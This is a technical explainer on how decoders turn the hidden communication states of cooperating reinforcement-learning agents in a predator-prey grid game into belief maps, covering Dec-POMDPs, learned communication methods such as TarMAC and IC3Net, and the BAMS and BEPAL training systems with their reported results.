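# Decoding the hidden communication states of cooperating reinforcement-learning agents into belief maps

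## Cooperating agents, learned messages and beliefs

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several software agents act in a shared environment and learn by trial and error, each adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward. When the agents work as a team, designers often give them a channel for messages and let training determine what the messages contain. The messages are usually vectors, ordered lists of numbers that no human can read. A decoder, a second neural network trained on those vectors, can turn them into pictures of where an agent seems to believe its teammates and target are and which areas have been explored. Researchers call these pictures belief maps. They draw on two older lines of research, one on how agents learn to communicate and one on how a decision-maker should keep track of what it cannot see.

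### The predator-prey game

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent Cooperative Games Using Belief Map Assisted Training*, trained agents to play predators searching a square grid for one prey, which does not move in the basic version of the game. A typical board has 12×12 cells and five predators. Each predator sees only the 3×3 patch around it, one sixteenth of the board. At each step it moves up, down, left or right, or stays still. It receives a penalty of 0.05 per step until it reaches the prey, where it stays without further penalty. The team completes the game if all five predators reach the prey within 40 steps.

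An agent that arrives after 10 steps has therefore lost 0.5, and one that arrives after 30 steps has lost 1.5. Only speed counts, and every predator has to reach the prey, so a predator that finds it early helps the team most by telling the others.

The rules vary a little between papers. In the earlier version, from *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018), a predator that has reached the prey keeps earning a positive reward until the episode ends. In the cooperative variant, that reward grows with the number of predators that have arrived. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. The game is still used, and Kaman (2026) ran it on 10×10 and 20×20 boards in *When to Communicate*.

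### The game as a decision process

Theorists model such games as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes (Dec-POMDPs), which Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) set out in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. "Decentralised" means that each agent picks its own action, and "partially observable" means that no agent sees the full state of the world. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the actions taken in it. The components below come from Amato's (2024) *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and are shown beside their counterparts in the game.

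| Symbol | Meaning | In the predator-prey game |
|---|---|---|
| I | the set of agents | five predators |
| S | the possible states, with a starting distribution b₀ | the positions of the predators and the prey |
| Aᵢ | the actions open to agent i | up, down, left, right, stay |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the state and all the actions | the rules of movement |
| R | the team's reward | −0.05 for each predator still searching |
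| Oᵢ | the observations agent i may receive | the possible contents of a 3×3 patch |
| O | the probability of each observation, given the actions and the new state | certainty: a predator sees what is there |
| H | the horizon, or number of steps | 40 |
| γ | a discount between 0 and 1 on later rewards | a setting of the training algorithm |

Even this toy has many states. Five predators and a prey on 144 cells can stand in 144⁶ arrangements, about nine trillion.

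Each agent follows a policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), which gives the probability of each action aᵢ given the agent's history hᵢ, the record of its own past actions and observations. The team aims to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards. The policy needs the history because a single observation is rarely enough. For example, a predator that forgot where it had been could search the same corner twice. Amato notes that policies based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the past.

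Exhaustive search for the best policies is infeasible. In Amato's example of four agents with four actions and five observations each, playing for ten steps, the number of possible joint policies has more than 23 million digits. Researchers therefore train neural networks to find good policies. Since a history gets longer at every step but a network needs an input of fixed size, they use recurrent networks, which carry a vector called the hidden state from one step to the next. At each step, the network combines the old hidden state with the new observation and any incoming messages to produce a new hidden state, which the policy uses to choose an action. In Luo and colleagues' agents, the hidden state has 64 numbers.

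Agents are usually trained with more information than they have during play. In centralised training with decentralised execution, which Amato (2024) surveys in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, the training algorithm may use any available information, including the true state of the simulator. After training, each agent can use only the information it receives locally. Belief maps depend on this arrangement because the simulator's state includes the prey's true position, which provides the correct map for training a decoder.

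### How agents came to learn their own messages

Amato describes a theoretical result that agents should share all their observations at every step if messages are free, instant and noiseless. They would then have little to learn about communicating. Real channels have limits, so agents need to decide what to send, when and to whom.

Designers long made these choices themselves. In robot soccer, for example, they programmed each robot to announce its position and its distance from the ball. In 2016 two groups replaced such hand-written protocols with learned ones. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) explained that learning from reward alone is difficult because a useful message brings no reward until the receiver responds to it correctly, so a sender that finds a good signal early may be discouraged from using it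 again. Their method, DIAL, connects the sender's output directly to the receiver's input during training, so the receiver's error flows back through the channel and indicates how each number in the message should change. After training, DIAL rounds the messages to discrete symbols.

CommNet, from Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, keeps the messages continuous. Each of J agents receives the average of the other agents' hidden states:

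c_j = (1/(J − 1)) · Σ h_k, summed over all agents k other than j.

Cars controlled by CommNet got through a simulated road junction without a collision 90% of the time, even though they could not see one another. But averaging can dilute useful information. In a team of five predators where only one has seen the prey, that predator's hidden state makes up only a quarter of what each teammate receives, and the other three quarters may contain nothing useful.

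IC3Net adds a learned gate with which each agent chooses, at each step, whether to send its hidden state. An agent's communication rate is the share of steps at which it sends. Singh and colleagues found that predators with a common interest kept their gates open almost all the time, while competing predators stopped sending once they had reached the prey. On a 20×20 board with ten predators, in a setting where each agent's reward did not depend on the others, IC3Net finished in 52.4 steps on average, against 76.5 for CommNet. When the researchers fixed the gates open but kept IC3Net's other change, a separate reward for each agent, the team needed only 50.2 steps, so the gate does not explain the improvement over CommNet.

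Gates act on the sender's side, and *TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2018) also lets the receiver weigh incoming messages, through a mechanism called attention. Each message has two parts, a short signature and a longer vector with the content. The receiver computes a query from its own hidden state and compares it with every signature. The better the match, the larger the weight on that sender's content, and the weights add up to one. A predator still searching could thus give most of the weight to a teammate standing on the prey. A separate output layer computes TarMAC's messages from the sender's hidden state, so they are not copies of it. Luo and colleagues combine gates with attention and go back to sending the hidden state itself, so in their system a decoder that reads an agent's hidden state also reads its messages.

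### Why the vectors are unreadable, and why designers keep them

Nobody assigns a meaning to the numbers in these vectors. Training adjusts senders and receivers together and can produce any code that earns reward. Shuffling the 64 entries of the hidden state and rearranging the network's weights to match would leave the agents' behavior unchanged. An entry's position therefore has no fixed meaning, and a second training run will generally produce a different code. In *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a review of 29 publications, Wittner (2026) observes that learned protocols are often difficult to interpret, especially in the systems that perform better.

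Sukhbaatar and colleagues made an early attempt to read learned messages. They recorded the hidden states and communication vectors of the cars in their road junction task and projected them onto two dimensions. The hidden states were spread widely, whereas the communication vectors fell into clusters, many of them close to zero. They took this to mean that the cars mostly kept quiet unless they had something to pass on. Such a plot can show that an agent is sending something, but identifying the content of the message takes further work.

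Human observers would find agents easier to understand if the agents exchanged words or maps. Das and colleagues considered discrete tokens but decided against them for all-machine teams because they make training harder. Luo and colleagues add that hand-designed messages tend to work badly with reinforcement learning, since the designer does not know in advance which features the policy will need.

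Limited bandwidth is another reason, particularly in robot exploration. *Privileged Reinforcement and Communication Learning for Distributed, Bandwidth-limited Multi-robot Exploration* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) cites a requirement of about 2 megabits per second for sending a grid map of free and occupied space, while underwater links rarely exceed 100 kilobits per second. The paper's simulated robots instead broadcast 64 learned numbers, or 256 bytes per message. With four robots, this cut traffic by 99.2%, and the robots travelled 2.4% further than under a conventional planner that shared full maps. With eight robots and no retraining, the robot that travelled furthest in each run covered 168.9 metres on average, against 182.2 under the conventional planner. Sharing maps as well as learned messages reduced that distance to 150.1 metres, so the messages evidently leave out some useful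 information.

The argument from bandwidth does not carry over to the predator-prey game. Three yes-or-no facts about each of 144 cells fit into 54 bytes, while the learned vector's 64 four-byte numbers take up 256. In a world this small, the case for the learned vector rests on ease of training.

### What a belief is

In decision theory, a belief is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, given what an agent has seen and been told. The belief b(s) = P(s | h, b₀) is the probability of state s given the history h and the starting distribution b₀. For a single agent, a belief can replace the whole history because it retains everything in the history that matters for choosing the best action. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) credits this result to Åström, who proved it in 1965.

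New evidence changes a belief by a fixed rule. For a team that shares every action and observation, *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) states it as

b′(s′) = η · O(o′ | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s).

The sum on the right moves the old belief forward in time, according to how the world may have changed after the actions a. The factor O(o′ | s′, a) then weights each state s′ by the probability of seeing o′ if s′ were the true state. The constant η rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

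In the predator-prey game, we only need to track the belief about the prey's position, which has one probability for each of the 144 cells. At the start, every cell has probability 1/144, or about 0.0069. The prey stands still, so the sum leaves these probabilities unchanged. A predator then looks at its 3×3 patch and finds it empty. The probability of this observation is 0 if the prey is in one of those nine cells and 1 if it is anywhere else. That leaves 135 cells at 1/144 each, for a total of 135/144. Dividing by this total gives each remaining cell a probability of 1/135, or about 0.0074.

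Next a teammate reports 15 other empty cells, the number a predator has seen after two steps in a straight line. This leaves 120 candidates, each with probability 1/120, or about 0.0083. If the receiver had already seen four of those 15 cells, 124 candidates would remain. An ideal belief in this game thus stays almost flat for most of the search, until an agent sights the prey and all the probability moves to one cell in a single step. If the prey moved at random, the sum would also affect the belief. One step after a sighting in open ground, a prey choosing evenly among the five moves would have probability 1/5 of being in each of five cells.

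With several agents, computing a belief also requires accounting for how teammates behave. Suppose a teammate sends nothing. If it always broadcasts a sighting, the prey is not in its patch, and a receiver that knows where the teammate is could rule out those cells too. If its gate sometimes stays shut even when it sees the prey, silence is much weaker evidence. Because the right conclusion depends on the teammate's policy, *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) defines a multi-agent belief as a distribution over states and over the other agents' policies. Agents also cannot compute the whole team's belief during execution because, as *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) explains, they have no access to one another's actions and observations.

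### From hidden state to belief map

Training, by contrast, shapes a hidden state to earn reward. The hidden state need not follow the rules of probability, its entries need not add up to one, and none of them corresponds to a particular cell. If a predator would make the same moves whether each remaining cell had a probability of 1/135 or 1/120, distinguishing the two would earn it no extra reward. In *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Pritz and Leung (2025) extend this objection to recurrent agents in general, arguing that representations learned from reward alone do not predict the features of the underlying state and include no notion of uncertainty. They instead train a separate model of p(s | h), the probability of the state given an agent's history, before any learning from reward begins.

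Kaman adds a layer to each agent that converts its hidden state into eight positive numbers that sum to one, and calls the result a belief. The agents then communicate when their distributions differ by more than a set amount. But this layer, too, learns only from reward, and nothing ties any of the eight categories to a fact about the board. Its output is therefore not a belief as defined above, which requires a probability distribution over known states of the world.

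Still, there is reason to expect that a hidden state holds much of what a belief would. To search well, an agent has to retain some information about where it has looked and what messages it has received, so that it can act on that information later. Researchers use decoders to investigate experimentally how much the agent retains and in what form.

A belief map is the output of such a decoder laid out on the grid, with one value per cell in each layer. For the 12×12 game, Luo and colleagues show maps with three layers: the agents' locations, the prey's location and the explored area. Their decoder thus expands a vector of 64 numbers into 432 values, which can be viewed as three heat maps. Ma and colleagues use "belief map" for the partial map that each of their robots explicitly builds from its sensors. A decoded map, by contrast, is a second network's estimate from the hidden state, and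 whether its values can be read as probabilities depends on how that network was trained.

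## How a decoder turns an agent's hidden state into a map

The three-layer maps described above come from the Belief-map Assisted Multi-agent System (BAMS), which Luo and colleagues published in September 2023 in the proceedings of the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Its decoder learns at the same time as the agents, and its errors also change the agents' networks. *Efficient and Fair Decentralized Task Allocation Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles*, Qiu's January 2023 report to the US Air Force, includes several details about BAMS that the conference paper leaves out.

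Each predator runs five components: an observation encoder, an attention module for incoming messages, a recurrent network that maintains the hidden state, a policy network that picks actions, and the map decoder. According to Qiu, all predators share one set of weights. Two predators with the same hidden state would therefore have the same action probabilities and the same belief map. On a 12×12 board, the main quantities have these sizes:

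| Symbol | Meaning | Size |
|---|---|---|
| oᵢ(t) | what predator i observes at step t | 3 or 4 layers of 12×12 cells |
| gᵢ(t) | predator i's gate | 0 or 1 |
| mᵢ(t) | the message predator i sends | 64 numbers |
| qᵢ(t), kⱼ(t) | the receiver's query and the key of predator j's message | 16 numbers each |
| vⱼ(t) | the content taken from predator j's message | 64 numbers |
| cᵢ(t) | all incoming content, combined | 64 numbers |
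| hᵢ(t), sᵢ(t) | hidden state and cell state | 64 numbers each |
| bᵢ(t) | belief map | 432 values, or 576 with obstacles |

### From observation and messages to a hidden state

At the start of step t, predator i receives its observation as a grid the size of the whole board, blank outside the 3×3 patch the predator can see. The encoder E, a convolutional network, slides a small square of weights, called a kernel, across the grid. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the entries underneath and adds up the products. From these sums it produces a vector of features, E(oᵢ(t)).

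The predator also has its teammates' messages from the previous step. Predator j's message is its hidden state multiplied by its gate:

mⱼ(t−1) = gⱼ(t−1) · hⱼ(t−1).

Since the gate is 1 or 0, predator j sends either all 64 numbers or a vector of zeros. It cannot send only the part of its hidden state that concerns the prey.

The attention module then weighs the messages by TarMAC's method. Two linear layers on the receiver's side compute the key kⱼ(t), which corresponds to TarMAC's signature, and the content vector vⱼ(t) from each message, and a third computes the receiver's query qᵢ(t). The weights and the combined message are

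wᵢⱼ(t) = exp(qᵢ(t)·kⱼ(t) / √d) / Σₙ exp(qᵢ(t)·kₙ(t) / √d)

cᵢ(t) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(t) · vⱼ(t).

The dot product qᵢ·kⱼ multiplies matching entries of the query and key and adds the results, so it is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. The exponentials make every weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to one. Both sums run over all N predators, including the receiver itself. Das and colleagues found that agents did better when they could also attend to their own messages.

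The constant d controls how sharply the receiver concentrates on the best match. Das and colleagues set it to the length of the keys, which would be 16 in BAMS, but Luo and colleagues describe it as the size of the hidden state, which is 64. Suppose one sender's key has a dot product of 12 with the query and the other four have 0. The matching sender gets 83% of the weight with d = 16 and 53% with d = 64.

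The four senders with a score of 0 could have kept their gates shut. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025), which presents BEPAL, a successor to BAMS, defines the key and content layers as plain matrix multiplications. A message of zeros then has a key of zeros and no content. It adds nothing to cᵢ(t) but still takes a share of the weight, so even silent teammates dilute a message somewhat.

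BAMS applies each gate before the message leaves the sender, so if every gate is shut, cᵢ(t) is zero and no message gets through. Luo and colleagues found an error in TarMAC's code, which applied the gates on the receiver's side, inside the attention step. Qiu explains that when all senders had shut their gates, the receiver gave all the messages equal attention weights and so received them anyway.

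A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common type of recurrent network, now merges the new information with the old:

hᵢ(t), sᵢ(t) = LSTM(E(oᵢ(t)), cᵢ(t), hᵢ(t−1), sᵢ(t−1)).

The cell state s is the LSTM's internal store. Learned weights determine how much of each old entry to keep and how much new information to add, and the LSTM then computes the hidden state h from the result. The policy, the outgoing message and the decoder all use h, not s. If the LSTM keeps a fact in s but doesn't currently pass it on to h, the fact will be missing from the map, even though it could influence the agent later.

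Luo and colleagues number the updated vectors t+1 instead of t. Taken literally, their equations mean that a predator acts at step t on a hidden state that does not yet include what it sees at step t. The numbering above follows a 2026 version of *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* by Huang, Khan and colleagues, where the agent updates its hidden state and then acts on it in the same step. With this numbering, a predator that sees the prey at step 7 can tell its teammates at step 7, and they can use the message from step 8, which is also the earliest step at which their maps can show its effect.

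### Choosing a move and setting the gate

A single-layer network turns the hidden state into probabilities for the five moves and for sending or withholding the message. In the published system, the predator draws its actions at random according to these probabilities, while in Qiu's earlier description it always takes the most probable one. If the probability of sending is 0.3, a predator that draws at random sends in three out of ten such situations, but one that always takes the likelier option never sends. With random draws, a single silent step in a recorded game is therefore weak evidence of what the predator has learned to communicate.

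Another single-layer network, the critic, estimates the total future reward from a given hidden state. It helps train the policy but is not used to choose actions during play.

### From 64 numbers to 432

The decoder D takes the same hidden state and produces the belief map:

bᵢ(t) = D(hᵢ(t)).

Without obstacles, the map has 3×12×12 = 432 values, nearly seven for every number in the hidden state. With obstacles, a fourth layer brings the total to 4×12×12 = 576, or nine for every number. The hidden state is the decoder's only input, so the maps of two moments can differ only if their hidden states differ.

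A cell can have a 1 in more than one layer. If a predator stands on the prey, the correct map has a 1 for that cell in the predator, prey and explored layers. The predator layer shows that a predator is in a cell, but not which predator.

Luo and colleagues treat the decoder as the reverse of the observation encoder and build it from transposed convolutions. Qiu describes it as one linear layer followed by two transposed convolutional layers, with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero. Each output of the linear layer is a weighted sum of all 64 entries of the hidden state, so each entry can affect any region of the board. The transposed convolutions then expand the result into a full grid.

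*A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) explains transposed convolution by starting from an ordinary convolution. A 3×3 kernel fits onto a 4×4 grid in four positions, so the convolution turns 16 numbers into 4. We can write this as multiplication by a matrix with 4 rows and 16 columns. Multiplying by the transpose of that matrix, which swaps its rows and columns, turns 4 numbers into 16.

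In practice, the transposed convolution works like a stamp. It multiplies the whole kernel by one input number, places the result on the output grid, and repeats this for the next input number one cell along. Where stamps overlap, it adds them. Take a 2×2 input with 1 in the top left corner, 2 in the bottom right and zeros elsewhere, and a 3×3 kernel of ones. The output is

```
1  1  1  0
1  3  3  2
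1  3  3  2
0  2  2  2
```

The stamp of ones covers the top left, the stamp of twos covers the bottom right, and the four cells in the middle receive both. A trained kernel has nine different weights instead of nine ones, so each stamp can have its own pattern. Real decoders also stack many such grids and combine them.

Neither Qiu nor Luo and colleagues give the size of the kernels, but we can check that two layers are enough for a 12×12 board. The guide gives the width of the output as

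s(i − 1) + k − 2p,

where i is the width of the input, k the width of the kernel, s the number of cells between neighbouring stamps and p the number of rows or columns trimmed from each edge. If the linear layer produces 3×3 grids and both transposed layers use k = 4, s = 2 and p = 1, the width grows from 3 to 6 and then to 12.

The guide also warns that a transposed convolution restores the shape of the original grid but not necessarily its contents. The BAMS decoder therefore reverses the encoder only in that it goes from a small vector to a large grid. It has to learn from examples how to fill that grid, and the examples have to cover the whole board, whereas the encoder's input covers only one predator's patch.

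This kind of decoder works only in a world that fits on a grid. For BEPAL, Huang, Katz and colleagues replaced the map with a list of predicted coordinates and directions of movement for each agent, which also works on a simulated football pitch. The list records each agent separately, whereas the predator layer of a BAMS map merges them. In the predator-prey game, Huang, Khan and colleagues use coordinates for the predators and prey, and grids for obstacles and the explored area.

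### Building the correct map

During training, a central controller with access to the simulator's full state tracks all the predators and draws a ground-truth map at every step. Under the rule Qiu gives, a cell counts as observed once any agent has seen it. If no agent has seen a cell, the controller sets all its other entries to false, whatever the cell really contains. The published paper does not state this rule, so the final system may have handled unobserved cells differently.

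If five predators start a game with patches that do not overlap or extend past the edge of the board, the explored layer of the ground-truth map at the first step has 45 ones and 99 zeros. The predator layer has five ones, because each predator stands in the middle of its own patch and is never hidden by the rule. Unless a predator starts next to the prey, the prey layer is all zeros, and a perfectly accurate decoder would leave it blank.

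Suppose predator 1 sights the prey at step 7. The prey's cell then changes from 0 to 1 in the ground-truth map for all five predators. Luo and colleagues index the ground-truth map by agent, as Gᵢ(t), but Qiu's rule uses no agent-specific information. Even if predator 2 is on the other side of the board and has received no message from predator 1, training would still score predator 2's map against one that shows the prey.

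When the prey stands still, the ground-truth map therefore contains what the team would know if all its members pooled their observations instantly. An individual predator can match this map only if its teammates send useful messages. If the prey moved, the map could contain more than the team knew. Observed cells stay observed, so a prey that returned to one would appear on the map even when no predator could see it.

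### Combining the map loss with the reinforcement-learning loss

BAMS trains all five components together. The loss for each agent is

L = α · L_map + β · L_RL,

where α and β are fixed numbers that set the importance of each part. The map loss is

L_map = Σₜ MSE(Gᵢ(t), bᵢ(t)).

MSE stands for mean squared error. The training program subtracts each of the 432 decoded values from the correct one, squares the differences, and averages the squares. The sum adds these averages over the steps of the game.

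All entries count equally in this average, so the prey's position accounts for very little of the map loss, even though it is the most useful fact in the game. If the decoder leaves the prey layer blank after a sighting, the one missing cell adds 1/432, or about 0.002, to the loss for that step. Missing 20 explored cells adds 20/432, or about 0.046.

The reinforcement-learning loss measures the critic's error:

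L_RL = Σₜ [r(t) + γ · V(hᵢ(t+1)) − V(hᵢ(t))]².

r(t) is the reward at step t, V(h) is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose γ is 1 and the critic estimates −1.00 before a move. The predator receives the usual penalty of 0.05, and the critic then estimates −0.90. The expression in brackets is −0.05 − 0.90 + 1.00 = 0.05, so the move was slightly better than expected. Training corrects the critic's estimate and makes the chosen move more likely in similar situations. The second adjustment, called a policy gradient, uses the bracketed expression without squaring it. Qiu counts it as a separate action loss and describes the total as a sum of three parts.

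Luo and colleagues do not report the values of α and β. If α were zero, the decoder would learn nothing and the agents would train on reward alone, while a very large α would make training favour accurate maps over good play. Huang, Katz and colleagues set the corresponding weights in BEPAL by hand. They used 0.05 divided by the number of agents for predictions of movement, and 0.5 for predictions of the teammates' rewards.

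The two losses also differ in how much feedback they provide. In a game of 40 steps, five predators receive 200 rewards, most of which are the same penalty of 0.05 and don't indicate what a predator should have known. The same game provides 86,400 comparisons between decoded and correct map values, each for a particular cell and kind of fact.

### How a map error changes a teammate's messages

In BAMS, the map loss changes the agents as well as the decoder. If it changed only the decoder, the maps would improve but the agents would stay the same. The training program calculates gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to a small change in any number that contributed to the map. It works backwards from the map to the hidden state, then to everything that went into the hidden state, and adjusts the weights along that path to reduce the loss.

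In the earlier example, predator 1 sees the prey at step 7 and sends its hidden state. At step 8, predator 2 has received the message, but its map shows only 0.1 at the prey's cell, where the correct value is 1. The gradient of this error first reaches the decoder's weights, which change so that the same hidden state would give a higher value at that cell. The gradient then passes through predator 2's hidden state and adjusts the LSTM so that the hidden state records the message more clearly. Finally, it reaches the attention module, where it can raise the weight on predator 1's message.

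The gradient finally crosses to the sender. Suppose that predator 1's hidden state at step 7 had differed by a small vector δ. With the attention weights held fixed, the combined message that predator 2 receives at step 8 would have changed by

w₂₁(8) · g₁(7) · W δ,

where W is the matrix that extracts the content from a message. The gradient travels back along the same path, multiplied by the same factors. The more attention predator 2 pays to the message, the more strongly its map error affects what predator 1 learns to send. Predator 1's hidden state also determines the key of its message, and along this second path the gradient adjusts how well the key matches predator 2's query.

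The gradient continues through the sender's hidden state into the sender's LSTM and observation encoder, and into the messages the sender received earlier. Qiu lists the observation encoder, the attention module and the LSTM as the parts the map feedback helps train. Luo and colleagues expect the map loss to help the agents converge on an effective communication protocol.

Shared weights strengthen this effect. BAMS averages the gradients of all agents and updates a single model, so a correction to how predator 1 sends messages changes how every predator sends them. The predators also share one decoder, which must decode each predator's hidden state. An ungated message is a copy of the sender's hidden state, so a message about the prey reaches the receiver in a form the shared decoder must already be able to decode.

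The map loss can train an agent through its message only when the agent's gate is open. If predator 1 had kept its gate shut, g₁(7) would be 0, and so would the expression above. Predator 2's map would still count as wrong, but no correction would reach predator 1 through the message it withheld. The error could only change how predator 2 uses the information it has, for example by encouraging a better guess.

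The gradient of the map loss cannot train the gate directly, because gradients measure the effect of small changes and the gate makes a random yes-or-no choice. Singh and colleagues train IC3Net's gate with REINFORCE, a method that makes a choice more probable when higher rewards follow it. BAMS also trains its gate from reward. The map loss therefore shapes the content of messages directly but affects the decision to send them only indirectly. It changes the hidden state on which the decision depends, and it may make messages more useful, so that sending them earns more reward.

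Training programs also often limit how far back in time a gradient can travel. CleanMARL's *Training details*, the documentation of a software library for multi-agent learning, describes the usual method, which is to split a game into short chunks and cut the gradient between them. The published training commands for IC3Net set this limit to 10 steps. With chunks of that length, a map error at step 20 could correct a message from step 11, but an error at step 25 could not. An agent could still remember a message from before the cut, but errors after the cut would not directly correct how that message was written. Neither Qiu nor Luo and colleagues report the limit used for BAMS.

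### Playing without the decoder

The policy network takes the hidden state as input, not the map. During play, the decoder's output does not feed back into the agents, so switching the decoder off changes none of their action probabilities or messages. Qiu notes that the agents do not need the decoder to play the game, and Huang, Khan and colleagues remove it from BEPAL after training. The decoder influences the agents only during training, when it helps shape the weights of the encoder, the attention module and the LSTM.

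Removing Kaman's belief layer, by contrast, would change the agents' behaviour, because their communication depends on its output.

Training with a decoder takes some extra computing time. Huang, Katz and colleagues measured 73.98 seconds per training epoch for BEPAL with its predictions and 68.67 seconds without them, an increase of about 8%. BEPAL's prediction layers are simpler than the BAMS decoder, so the increase for BAMS may differ.

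The decoder can produce maps while the agents act or later from recorded hidden states. It does not need a ground-truth map to do this, but without one nobody can check how accurate its maps are. Qiu describes the messages as encrypted, arguing that nobody can decode them without the trained model. That protection would weaken if an outsider could record the messages together with the true positions of the agents and the prey, because the outsider could then train a new decoder on those recordings.

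## How training with the map changes the agents

The agents play the game without the decoder, so it can only help them through training. Luo and colleagues measured that benefit by training a second system, BAMS-R, which is BAMS without the decoder and its map loss. The table shows the average number of steps each system needed when the prey stood still. The communication rates for BAMS come from Qiu, whose report gives the same step counts.

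| Board and team | Steps, BAMS-R | Steps, BAMS | Reduction | Communication rate, BAMS-R | Communication rate, BAMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7, 3 predators | 12.39 | 8.17 | 34.1% | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 12×12, 5 predators | 29.80 | 21.64 | 27.4% | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 20×20, 10 predators | 71.76 | 56.46 | 21.3% | 0.35 | 0.05 |

Training with the map shortened the game on every board, though by a smaller percentage on the larger ones. Luo and colleagues also tested a hand-written rule, under which predators sweep the board row by row and announce the prey's position once they see it. On the 20×20 board, the rule needed 68.90 steps, fewer than BAMS-R but more than BAMS.

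The headline percentages are less reliable than the table. In Qiu's report of January 2023, BAMS takes 27.5% fewer steps and trains 68% faster. The conference paper gives 34.62% and 66%, although the step counts did not change. Averaging the three reductions above gives 27.6%, close to the report's 27.5%. The same calculation gives 30.8% against IC3Net, 32.3% against the hand-written rule and 6.1% against TarMAC. None of these averages reaches 34.62%, which Qiu's report gives for a single comparison.

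### More messages or better ones?

Multiplying the communication rate by the number of steps and predators gives a rough count of messages per game. BAMS teams sent about 25, 29 and 28 messages on the three boards, and BAMS-R teams sent about 12, 6 and 251. On the two smaller boards, some of the advantage of BAMS may come from communicating more. On the largest board, BAMS finished sooner than BAMS-R with about a ninth as many messages.

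TarMAC's scores suggest that communication matters a great deal on the 12×12 board. TarMAC had no map loss, and its faulty gates could let withheld messages through. It needed 22.59 steps there, only 0.95 more than BAMS. The system without a decoder, which Qiu calls "M-TarMAC", is a version of TarMAC with this leak repaired, and it needed 29.80 steps. Agents trained on reward alone may do well when messages arrive regardless, but have trouble learning when to open a working gate. Neither paper tests this explanation. If it is right, the map loss would help mainly by making messages useful enough to send.

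The TarMAC score is uncertain, however. For a 12×12 board with five predators and no obstacles, Huang, Katz and colleagues report 34.59 steps for TarMAC, and Huang, Khan and colleagues report 39.15, just below the 40-step limit. Neither paper explains why its figure is so much higher.

The experiments with obstacles allow a cleaner comparison because BAMS and BAMS-R agents sent messages about equally often (on 5–7% and 6–8% of steps). Luo and colleagues trained both systems on 12×12 boards with 20 randomly placed obstacles and tested them with 10, 20 and 30. BAMS needed 31.80, 36.51 and 41.42 steps, which is 19%, 18% and 12% fewer than the 39.43, 44.78 and 46.92 that BAMS-R needed. The number of messages cannot explain this gain, so either the messages were more useful or the agents made better use of them and of their own observations.

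### Other team sizes and a moving prey

Luo and colleagues also took agents trained in teams of five and tested them, without further training, in teams of 2 to 15.

| Average steps with | 2 predators | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 33.36 | 27.40 | 25.94 | 20.47 | 15.56 |
| BAMS-R | 28.53 | 29.80 | 32.55 | 33.77 | 34.82 |
| BAMS | 23.04 | 21.64 | 19.32 | 18.76 | 18.88 |

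Larger BAMS teams were faster up to about ten predators, while larger BAMS-R teams were slower. With 15 predators, the hand-written rule beat both. (The rule's score for five predators conflicts with the 33.24 steps that the same paper gives elsewhere for a 12×12 board, so its row needs some caution.)

Luo and colleagues think agents trained without the map struggle to extract useful information as the number of messages grows. This explanation does not fit BAMS-R very well, because at its communication rate of 0.06 a team of 15 sends about one message per step, while a BAMS team of that size sends four or five. Another possible explanation is that a game ends only when the last predator arrives. A larger team whose predators search mostly on their own has to wait for the slowest of more searchers, but if they share sightings effectively, everyone benefits from the earlier first sighting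 that extra predators bring.

In another experiment, the prey could flee, and the game ended when one predator caught it. BAMS agents trained on this game from scratch needed 32.47 steps on average and sent messages 94% of the time. Agents that first trained with a stationary prey needed 14.76 steps and sent messages 1% of the time. Qiu, who reports slightly different figures for the second group, adds that the success rate rose from 31% to 85%. Both groups trained with the decoder, so the experiment shows the value of starting with an easier game but doesn't test the value of the map loss.

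### BEPAL: predicting teammates' movements and rewards

A map of the board is only one of many things a decoder can learn to predict. Huang, Katz and colleagues tested two others in BEPAL, which they published in November 2025. Its decoder makes both predictions from the agent's hidden state:

- **Motion.** A network with two layers predicts the positions and directions of movement of all agents over the next several steps, as well as the prey's position.
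- **Reward.** A single layer predicts how much reward each agent will still collect. In the predator-prey game, where the penalties stop on arrival, predicting a teammate's reward amounts to predicting when it will reach the prey.

The training loss is

L = L_RL + λ · L_aux

L_aux = Σₜ Σᵢ [μ · MSE(b̄(t), bᵢ(t)) + ν · MSE(p̄(t), pᵢ(t))].

Here bᵢ and pᵢ are agent i's predictions of motion and reward, and b̄ and p̄ are the correct values. The sums run over all steps and agents. The coefficients μ and ν weight the two predictions, and λ weights both relative to the reinforcement-learning loss.

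BEPAL needed fewer steps than BAMS on all three boards that Huang, Katz and colleagues tested. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

| Board and team | BAMS | BEPAL | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12×12, 5 predators | 21.64 ± 4.26 | 18.23 ± 2.41 | 15.8% |
| 16×16, 7 predators | 30.76 ± 6.98 | 29.38 ± 5.42 | 4.5% |
| 20×20, 5 predators | 53.79 ± 16.49 | 43.77 ± 8.48 | 18.6% |

Huang, Katz and colleagues describe the results on the two smaller boards as comparable. The table cannot show that predicting motion and reward is better than predicting a map, because BEPAL also has a different observation encoder, which uses attention to weigh a list of the objects in view.

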